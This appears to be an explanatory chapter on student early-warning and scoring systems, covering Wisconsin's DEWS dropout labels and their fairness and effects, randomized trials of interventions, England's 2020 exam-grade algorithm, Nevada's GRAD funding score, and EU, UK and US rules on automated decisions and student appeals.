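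## What happens after a student is flagged

A flag helps a student only if someone's response to it changes the outcome. The longest record of what happens after a flag comes from Wisconsin, where public schools had a statewide dropout model for about a decade.

### Wisconsin's red, yellow and green labels

In 2011, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling school districts. The governor cut the money from the budget, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. The next year, the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS).

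DEWS estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, race, gender, disability and family income, as well as facts about the school. The models combined methods such as random forests and boosted trees, not neural networks. The state trained new models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The model for the eighth-graders of 2020–21 was therefore trained on data from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

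The features could be out of date too. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that the state gave no exams in spring 2020, so those eighth-graders got scores based on their sixth-grade tests.

Each student received a score from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. If the score plus the margin was below 78.5, the student's label was red, for high risk. If the score minus the margin was above 78.5, the label was green. Otherwise, it was yellow. About 11% of students got a red label and 6% a yellow one. High school counselors, the main users, used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

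Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with whether they later graduated on time. Of the students labeled green, 97% did, compared with 83% of those labeled yellow and 70% of those labeled red. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that earlier work on DEWS had estimated. The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but they ranked students in roughly the right order.

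### Two findings about race

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. This agrees with the 70% above. Students were labeled red if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75%, so many of them were still likely to graduate.

The Markup also found that these predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students. Both can be true if The Markup's rate is the share of graduating students who had received a red label. Here is an invented example:

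| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Red labels | 50 | 400 |
| Red labels on students who graduate | 40 | 260 |
| Share of red labels that are right | 20% | 35% |
| Share of graduates with a red label | 4% | 35% |

A red label is right more often for the Black students, but a Black graduate is eight times as likely to have been given one. The COMPAS case involved the same conflict between fairness measures.

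Perdomo and colleagues also found that, among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had DEWS scores of around 35 and non-White students had scores closer to 60. Both groups got red labels, but a counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students before non-White students with the same chance of graduating.

The state could have corrected this by raising White students' scores, but that would have widened the gap in false alarms by removing more red labels from White students than from others.

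### Did a red label help?

To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Comparing students with red and green labels wouldn't show this, because the two groups were different to begin with. A student whose score plus margin was 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got a yellow one, though the two were almost equally likely to graduate. If the students just below the cutoff graduated more often than the trend in scores would predict, the red label probably caused the difference.

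They took the 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, and fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side. At the cutoff, the line for students with the red label was 4.8 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped a lot, a little or not at all. The Markup's summary of this research says that DEWS had no effect, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

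The true effect may well have been below 4.8 points. Doubling the width of the window, to include 3,461 students, lowered the estimate to 2.4 points. It was 1.8 points for non-White students and almost zero for girls, though these estimates are even less certain. The design covers only students near the cutoff, most of whom would have graduated anyway. It can't measure the effect on students with very low scores, or show what would have happened without DEWS.

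On October 12, 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores off the schools' dashboards. It told districts in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. It didn't mention race or The Markup's investigation in the letter. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

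### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two boosted-tree models on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, about 40,000. One model used every feature. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes, so it couldn't tell apart students from the same environment.

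Of the 11% of students with the lowest scores from the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% with the lowest scores from the school-based model. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring raised any student's chance of graduating by five points, unless the student was already almost certain to graduate, giving it to either group of about 4,400 students would produce about 220 more graduates.

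This conclusion depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If tutoring instead enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it produces about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. The full model's AUC was also about 0.08 higher, a larger gap than any between neural networks and boosted trees in the OULAD comparisons. However, the students the school-based model picked had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

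School-based targeting overlooks struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but weren't in the school-based model's high-risk group. The advantage is that a state can also help whole schools in ways it can't help one student, such as by making classes smaller. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

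The method works in Wisconsin because its school districts are so segregated by income and race. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying it to places like New York City. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues similarly shows that targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

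### Randomized trials in schools

The Wisconsin study had to rely on a natural experiment. Researchers elsewhere have assigned early warning systems at random, though most of those systems were simpler than DEWS.

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, assigned 37 Midwestern high schools to start using an early warning system in 2014–15 and 36 others to wait a year. The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year. After one year, the results were:

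| | Schools with the system | Schools without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Grade point average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. They are encouraging, but it's unclear what caused them. The schools with the system didn't review data more often than the others or offer more kinds of help. The trial was also too short to measure graduation, and fewer failed courses didn't lead to more students having enough credits.

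*Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) describes how Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) tested a more expensive program in 41 high schools in a southern state. Twenty of the schools got a half-time "promotion coach" who monitored ninth-graders' attendance, behavior and grades and organized help. The coach and outside support cost about $44,000 a year per school, according to IES, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education.

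Among 7,985 students, the program had no significant effect on passing courses. A small reduction in chronic absence appeared only after statistical adjustment; the unadjusted rates were 16.5% with a coach and 16.6% without. Every school in the state already had access to early warning data, so the trial mainly tested the coach's work rather than the value of having the data.

The largest trial did test the value of the predictions. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) studied about 4,000 primary schools in Guatemala, where more than a third of students dropped out between sixth and seventh grade. One group of schools got a half-day training on preventing dropout, a short manual and a letter from the education minister. A second group also got a list of the sixth-graders most at risk, according to a model. A third got the training,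 the list and reminders, and a fourth got nothing.

The program reduced dropout by 1.3 percentage points at a cost of less than $3 per student. The reduction was between 1.1 and 1.5 points in all three groups, so adding the list made no detectable difference. This is surprising because, when the government had earlier asked schools to report students at risk, they named fewer than 5% of those who later dropped out. But each report created extra paperwork, so teachers may have known about many more.

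### Randomized trials at universities

Plak and colleagues gave student counselors at a large Dutch university risk predictions for individual first-year students. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) reports that the predictions were accurate, but using them in counseling neither reduced dropout nor improved grades. The researchers suggest that counselors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations for how to help students.

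Trials of contacting students directly have had similar results. Sheffield Hallam University in England raises an alert when a student hasn't engaged with a course for 14 days, according to a report by TASO, a British organization that evaluates university programs. In trials there and at Nottingham Trent University, some students got only an email and others got an email and a phone call. The higher-education site Wonkhe reported that the two groups' engagement afterward was almost identical.

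*Promising Practices for Management* (2024) describes how Curtin University in Australia contacted first-year students who had used a course's learning platform 15 or fewer times in the first three weeks. The blog Higher Education Whisperer (2025) reports that these students were more likely than students who got no offer of help to withdraw early, which kept a fail off their record, but were no more likely to pass. Curtin University adds that students who had almost entirely disengaged did not benefit. Early withdrawal is a success for some students and not for others, but a college that counted only withdrawals would conclude that contacting students had done harm.

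TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) covers 13,122 students in three groups. In one group, the university identified students at risk with a wellbeing survey, and in another with a model that predicted whether they would continue their studies. Students at risk in these two groups got an email about counseling or online self-help, while the third group got no email. Neither method had a significant effect on how many students sought support or withdrew. Students opened 17.7% of the emails and clicked on a link in 2.1%.

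One study without random assignment had more positive results. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) used statistical matching to evaluate AI-guided support and found that the support reduced course failure but didn't speed up degree completion. Matching can't rule out that the students who got support differed from the others in ways the records don't show.

### Why the effects are weak

A trial can fail because the system flags the wrong students, because staff don't act on the flags, or because the help doesn't work. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a better model would address only the first.

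The predictions in the Dutch trial and in Wisconsin were fairly accurate, so poor ranking was not the main problem. But a model can rank risk well and still pick students who need different help from what is on offer. An email about counseling is unlikely to help a student who is at risk of leaving because of money problems. Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do* reports that two methods at Northumbria flagged 3,093 students between them, but only 261 were flagged by both. If the 3,093 came from all 13,122 participants, two unrelated methods could have overlapped by as many as 214 students by chance.

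Bowers reports that in a national sample of American high school students, 38% of dropouts disliked school and had low, falling grades. Another 53% generally liked school and had low grades that were rising too slowly. The remaining 9% had mostly good grades and often left after an event such as becoming pregnant or learning that they lacked a course. A program that reconnects students with school might work well for the first group and do little for the others. If it halved dropout in the first group alone, total dropout would fall by 19%. The second group would probably need tutoring, and the third might need a counselor to check their credits early.

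Staff often don't use the tools fully. In the trial by Faria and colleagues, nearly all schools carried out little of the planned process, partly because it took too much time, according to AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students*. In the southern trial, 18 promotion coaches examined the data every week, but only nine held team meetings every two weeks and only eight talked with parents as often as planned. Students did better where coaches did more, though those schools may have been easier to work in.

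About two thirds of Wisconsin districts logged in at least once a year. But only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions. One superintendent said of the state, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

Using the flags better won't be enough if the help is weak. In the Northumbria trial, emails made no difference whichever method chose the recipients. The trial can't show whether the analytics also found the wrong people, as Wonkhe concludes they did, because no effective help was available to either group. Northumbria staff also said they couldn't have met the students' needs without more resources.

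A college could distinguish between these explanations by offering help to a random half of its flagged students and a random half of a sample of unflagged ones, and recording who received it. If those who received help did no better in either group, the college should change the help before it pays for a better model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropout from 20% to 17%, it would need about 5,200 flagged students, half of them offered help. Most colleges would have to combine several years of students or work together to reach that number.

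### Harm from the label

If a flag brings no useful help, no benefit offsets any harm it does. The label could discourage the student or lead teachers to expect less of them. Students who spoke to The Markup feared both. Kennise Perry, who had attended Milwaukee's public schools, said that listing children as high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance."

In a later article by The Markup, two Black high school students, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, said they were shocked that the state used race to predict who would graduate. Newton said the label was discouraging for students who were already struggling. They had learned about DEWS only from a reporter, so their accounts show how students react to the idea of such a system, not the effects of being labeled. Townsend also described a counselor who wouldn't recommend her for advanced courses after her grades had slipped. She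 took two anyway, with encouragement from Newton and her parents, and enjoyed them. She didn't attribute the counselor's advice to DEWS, but a red label could easily prompt the same advice.

Staff can also use a label for purposes other than helping the student. Middle schools in Racine, Wisconsin, once used DEWS to choose students for a program that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A false alarm harms a student much more when it leads to placement in a program like this than when it leads to an offer of tutoring.

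There is little measured evidence of harm. The Markup concluded that DEWS may have worsened how educators saw students of color, but it didn't measure educators' expectations. For Wisconsin students near the cutoff, the confidence interval makes it unlikely that a red label lowered the graduation rate by more than about two percentage points compared with a yellow one. This doesn't rule out harm to a student's confidence or choice of courses, and a yellow label may carry a stigma too. In Guatemala, principals in all three program groups came to expect that their students would benefit more from further education, and they became more confident in their own ability to help. The list of at-risk students there came with training on how to respond.

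Researchers could test whether a flag lowers teachers' expectations by showing some teachers a student's record with the flag and others the same record without it. Until somebody does, it seems sensible to show staff the reason for concern and a suggested action, such as "missed two assignments, offer tutoring", instead of a red mark next to a name.

### A better model or more help

The number of failures a college prevents is roughly

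n · r · e,

where n is the number of students it helps, r is the share of them who would otherwise fail, and e is the share of those whom the help saves. A better model raises only r. Suppose a college helps 100 students, 45 of whom would fail, and saves one in ten of those. It could improve in three ways:

| | Students helped | Would otherwise fail | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 45 | 4.5 |
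| Better model | 100 | 55 | 5.5 |
| More staff | 150 | 63 | 6.3 |
| Help that saves one in five | 100 | 45 | 9 |

The additional 50 students are at lower risk, so only 18 of them would fail without help, but hiring staff still prevents more failures than improving the model. The better model could be the right choice if it costs much less. It is also worth more when the current list is inaccurate and each place is expensive, as with a full scholarship. If the help doesn't prevent any failures, the model's accuracy makes no difference.

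*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies the trade-off between improving a model and expanding the capacity to screen people. It uses mathematics and a real case to show that prediction isn't always the most important part of a screening system.

A college can also improve its predictions simply by waiting for more data, as in the OULAD comparisons. But *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) points out that waiting leaves fewer chances to help early. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026), which uses DEWS as one of its examples, adds that the students at highest risk leave first, so the ranking improves for those who remain, after the students most worth helping have left.

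Suppose 150 students will drop out, 40 of them before week eight. In week four, a list of 100 students includes all 40 of these, because their trouble is obvious, and 20 of the other 110. By week eight, the model is much better and finds 55 of the 110, or half instead of 18%. But the first 40 have already left, so the college reaches 55 students who need help instead of 60. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* shows that early observations can reveal how many people will probably lose their chance of help in the next period, which is sometimes, but not always, enough to choose the best date.

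## Who answers for the decision

A student can decline tutoring they don't need, but not a failing grade or a rejection letter. When a score determines a student's grade or admission, or a school's funding, errors do more harm and are harder to undo, so the people who use it need stronger evidence that it's right.

Wisconsin's red labels were accurate enough to help a counselor decide which students to see first. But if a school had used them to turn students away on the grounds that they wouldn't graduate, it would have been wrong about seven in ten of those students.

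Using a score to decide an outcome can also hide the score's mistakes. A rejected applicant never takes the college's courses, so the college can't count how many of the applicants it rejected would have done well. An advisor who calls a flagged student, by contrast, may find out within minutes that nothing is wrong.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, a statistical model, not a neural network, set the exam grades of a whole year group. The government cancelled the summer exams on March 18, 2020, as the exam regulator Ofqual recounts in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Students were to get the grades they would most likely have achieved. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes how schools used their best judgment to submit a grade for each student. Schools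 also ranked their students in each subject.

Ofqual thought the teachers' grades were too generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, they would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25% in 2019 to about 38%. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep results close to those of earlier years, so it adjusted the grades as follows:

1. Work out what share of the school's students got each grade in the subject in 2017 to 2019.
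2. Correct these shares if the 2020 students had done better or worse than their predecessors in their exams at 16.
3. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. Adjust the grade boundaries slightly to keep the national results on target.

For the second step, let c be the share of the school's past students with at least an A. National data show what share to expect from those students' results at 16 (p) and from the 2020 students' results (q). If earlier results are available for a share r of the students, the corrected share is

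c + r(q − p).

Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A when 20% were expected to, and 30% of the 2020 students are expected to. If earlier results are available for the whole class, the model adds the 10-point rise in expected As to the past 10% and gives an A to 20% of the class, or four out of 20 students. If earlier results are available for only half the class, it gives an A to three.

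Suppose the school has also hired a much better chemistry teacher, and eight students would have earned an A. The model still awards four, because q − p measures only how good the students were at 16. The model corrected for covariate shift but assumed no concept shift, so improving schools lost out and declining ones gained. The ranking could also hurt individuals in any school. If 5% of a school's past students had failed, the student ranked last in a class of 20 could fail too, even if the teacher expected a C.

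Past results are a poor guide to how very small classes will perform, so Ofqual made an exception for them. Where a school's current and past classes averaged five students or fewer, students received their teachers' grades. Between five and 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the model's, and above 15 it used the model's. This was statistically reasonable, but private schools have more small classes, so their students kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, more than twice as much as in comprehensive schools.

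Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams. Teachers hadn't ranked anyone that year, so Ofqual ranked the students by their actual exam marks. This is a form of data leakage, since in 2020 the model had to rely on teachers' guesses about the order.

The results came out on August 13. The model had left 58.7% of the teachers' A-level grades unchanged, raised 2.2% and lowered 39.1%, about 280,000 in all. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or three. Students couldn't appeal against their teachers' grades or rankings. A school could appeal if, for example, it could show that its past results were a poor guide to its current students.

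Ofqual and the government dropped the model after four days of protests. A notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) dates the decision to August 17. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Nobody can know which of the two was usually more accurate, because the exams never took place. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned the following week, while the education secretary who had set the target stayed in office.

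The model did what its designers wanted for the national totals. But a student applies to university with about three grades, and an error in one of them isn't offset by an equally large error in the other direction for another student.

### Nevada's score for school funding

Nevada uses its score to decide how much money a student's school gets, not to decide anything about the student directly. The state used to count students as "at risk" if their families' incomes were low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. It now uses the GRAD score, a prediction of whether a student will graduate on time. Infinite Campus, the company that runs the state's student records system, calculates the score from about 70 facts about each student, including grades, attendance, behavior and economic stability. The company keeps the algorithm secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it's a neural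 network.

Scores run from 50 to 150, and a pupil initially needed 72 or less to count, according to The Nevada Independent. Education Week (2024) reports that a score can change as often as every day, but the state uses the one from October 1. State law limits the group to the fifth of pupils who most need help to graduate. The state's *At-Risk Definition History* compares the two systems:

| | School lunch eligibility, fiscal 2022 | GRAD score, fiscal 2024 |
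|---|---|---|
| Pupils funded as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The payment per pupil rose to almost 13 times its old level because the state spent 3.3 times as much in total and divided the money among a quarter as many pupils. If it had divided the larger sum among all 247,286 pupils, the payment would have been about $800 per pupil.

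Many schools with low-income students were angry. Education Week reports that one charter school network went from about 1,700 eligible pupils to 45. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry* describes a sharp drop at a Las Vegas charter school that serves many children living in poverty. Critics also objected to the algorithm's secrecy. In Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now argues that the state first decided how many pupils it wanted to pay for and then chose an algorithm that would keep to that number.

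*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report for the Nevada Department of Education by Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), makes the best case for the score. They argue that a measure tied to graduation directs money more precisely than a broad category such as family income, since not every poor child is likely to drop out. The score hasn't moved the money away from poor families, as 96% of the pupils it selects are eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. It selects 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils and 9% of White pupils.

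Their argument depends on the score being accurate, which they assume but don't test. They find that 60% of the selected pupils scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of the others. But according to New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024), test results are among the inputs to the score, so this gap would exist even if the score predicted graduation badly. The state could show whether the score is accurate by publishing how many pupils at each score graduated on time.

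The score also makes budgets less stable. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 27% of the at-risk pupils lost that status because their scores had changed, and a similar number gained it. Tanner and colleagues compared this with "direct certification", which automatically counts children whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance. Under that rule, only 12% would have lost the status because their family circumstances had changed. Statewide, the gains and losses almost canceled out, but the count in Washoe County, which includes Reno, fell by 36%.

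Some of the pupils who lost their status had presumably improved, perhaps with the help the money bought. Educate Nevada Now objects in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that these pupils then lose the resources that had helped them. Because the law fixes the share at one fifth, a pupil can also lose the status without improving if enough others do worse.

The state funding commission voted in March 2024 to drop the fixed fifth and let the State Board of Education set the number of pupils every two years. This requires a change in the law. In September 2025, the board was reviewing other measures, including chronic absence, according to minutes of the Commission on School Funding (2025). In May 2026, slides from the Commission on School Funding (2026) still listed the change as a possible topic for a bill. The legislature's next regular session starts in February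 2027.

Responsibility for the decision is divided. Lawmakers chose the fifth, the board chose the measure, and the company calculates the score. Only the company can fully explain to a principal why a pupil scored 74 instead of 71.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In education, there are four such uses: deciding admission or assigning students to schools and programs, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should get, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

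| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating university applications | Yes |
| Deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | Yes |
| Grading work that counts toward a final grade | Yes |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Placing students in special education | Yes |
| Adjusting the difficulty of exercises | No |
| Showing teachers students' engagement and progress | No |

The draft doesn't name dropout predictors. A model that advisors use to choose which students to call in week four most resembles the last row, so it's probably not high-risk. If the college uses the same scores to decide who may move on to the second year or who must take a remedial course, the model probably is high-risk. Knowledge tracing that only picks the next exercise isn't high-risk either, but it could become so if a teacher uses the program's reports to set final grades.

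A college can't avoid the rules by having a person sign off on the result. The Commission writes that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and its class depends on that purpose. Providers can exempt a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as a model does when it predicts a student's results from personal records.

Whether a product counts as high-risk depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, which could tempt a vendor to describe everything as "insights for teachers". But a college that uses such a product for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider under the Act and takes on all of a provider's duties. A European school would risk this if it used dropout scores to choose students for a special program, as the middle schools in Racine did.

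Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check that the training data are suitable and representative, document the system, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The deployer, here the college, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it uses the system on them. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Public institutions must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. A student who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask the college to explain the main reasons for it and how the system was used in making it.

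None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed them. For education, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and it's unclear whether retraining a model on new cohorts would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

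The classification could still change. The European Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy. Since February 2025, schools and universities have not been allowed to use AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out a network that detects boredom from webcam images.

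### Scores that others rely on

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives European students some protection. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of a university place would almost certainly meet that threshold, but an email offering tutoring wouldn't. The right has exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorized by a law that includes safeguards. Where an exception rests on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

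Colleges and vendors used to be able to avoid this article easily, because the vendor could say that it only calculated a score and the college could say that a person made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The same would probably apply to a vendor whose dropout score effectively determines who gets a scholarship, although the court hasn't ruled on an education case.

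The ruling came too late for the students of 2020, when the GDPR still applied in Britain. The UK's data protection regulator reported that year that Ofqual denied making automated decisions, on the grounds that teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Teachers had ranked their students, but in large classes no person decided whether a particular student got a B or a C, so this defense looks weak today.

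British law has since diverged from EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. These rules took effect in February 2026. The institution must tell the student about the decision and let the student comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. A decision doesn't count as automated if a person was meaningfully involved.

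### Student records in the United States

No general federal law in the United States gives students a comparable right. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 covers education records but not decisions about students. Parents, and students themselves once they turn 18 or enter college, can inspect the student's records within 45 days of asking. The school must also respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret them. A risk score kept in a student's file is probably an education record. Parents in Nevada could therefore ask to see their child's GRAD score, but the school would struggle to explain how it was calculated because the algorithm is secret.

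Students can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and get a hearing if it refuses. This works well for a wrong attendance figure. It's less clear when a predicted 60% risk of dropping out is inaccurate, since the prediction may be well calibrated even if the student graduates. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue a school for breaking FERPA. If a school does break it, the government can only withhold federal money.

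Some states have gone further. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about enrollment and educational opportunities. It required notice, reasons, a way to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. Lawmakers then postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so a college there should check which version now applies. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also cover education, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. But the regulations apply only to for-profit companies above a certain size, not to public universities or nonprofit colleges.

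### What an appeal needs

Suppose a college puts a student in a remedial mathematics course because a neural network predicted a 71% risk of failing the regular one, and the student appeals. The list of inputs, with dates, is the most useful thing the college can provide, because the student can check it without knowing any statistics. If the first assignment arrived by email and the platform recorded it as missing, the college can correct the entry and run the network again. But the college can do this only if its contract gives it access to the inputs, and many vendors don't offer that, according to the Ontario study.

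If the inputs are right, the student will want to know which of them mattered. Two common methods for explaining a network's predictions are SHAP, described earlier, and LIME. According to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), LIME creates artificial students by slightly changing the real student's features and gives more weight to those most like the real one. It then fits a simple model to the network's predictions for these artificial students and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

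The methods can disagree even on the toy network from the section on course results. Its final sum is 0.9 for a student who missed the first assignment and whose clicks are half a standard deviation below average, which gives the 71% risk. For an average student who handed in the assignment, the sum is −0.6. SHAP divides the difference of 1.5 between the two features, giving 1.125 to the missed assignment and 0.375 to the low clicks. LIME, if its artificial students stay very close to the real one, gives both features a weight of 1.5, with opposite signs. The assignment therefore looks three times as important as the clicks with SHAP, but only equally important with LIME. Neither is wrong, because SHAP compares the student with an average one, while LIME measures the effect of small changes in the features.

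Real networks have the same problem. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) applied five explanation methods to recurrent networks that predicted student success in five online courses. Different families of methods identified different features as important for the same networks and students. The choice of method affected the explanation more than the choice of course did. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) also found significant disagreement between LIME and SHAP, and the 26 university educators it interviewed disagreed about which explanations to trust. A college that picks one method and presents its top three features as "the reasons" is therefore giving the student a partly arbitrary explanation.

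A better explanation for an appeal states what would have changed the result. In the example, the risk would have been 35% if the student had handed in the assignment, and just under 50% with slightly more clicks than average. Anyone with access to the network can check these numbers by running it again. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that handing over a formula isn't enough, and that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also can't refuse just by calling its method a trade secret, because a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's rights.

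The student also needs to know how often the model has been wrong about similar students, because even a perfect explanation of the network doesn't show that its prediction is right. Suppose that last year 200 students had a predicted risk between 65% and 75%, all took the regular course, and 120 of them failed. Sending all 200 to the remedial course would have been a mistake for the 80 who passed. The college should also give this figure for the student's own group, where the group is large enough, and say what has changed since. The error for the current cohort isn't known yet, so a big change in the teaching or the exam is by itself a good reason to let a student who asks take the regular course.

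The last requirement is a person who is able and willing to overrule the score. Reviewers tend to follow a recommendation they have seen, so they should look at the student's work, and ideally set a short test, before they see the score. They also need time; no appeals office could have reviewed 280,000 lowered A-level grades before the universities filled their places.

The college can check whether its reviewers use their power to overrule the model. If it places 200 students like those above in the remedial course, about 80 of them don't belong there. If 50 of the 200 appeal and only one wins, the reviewers are almost certainly deferring to the model, unless the students who appeal are much weaker than the rest. The college could test this by letting a random half of those who lose their appeals take the regular course, with tutoring available, and counting how many pass.
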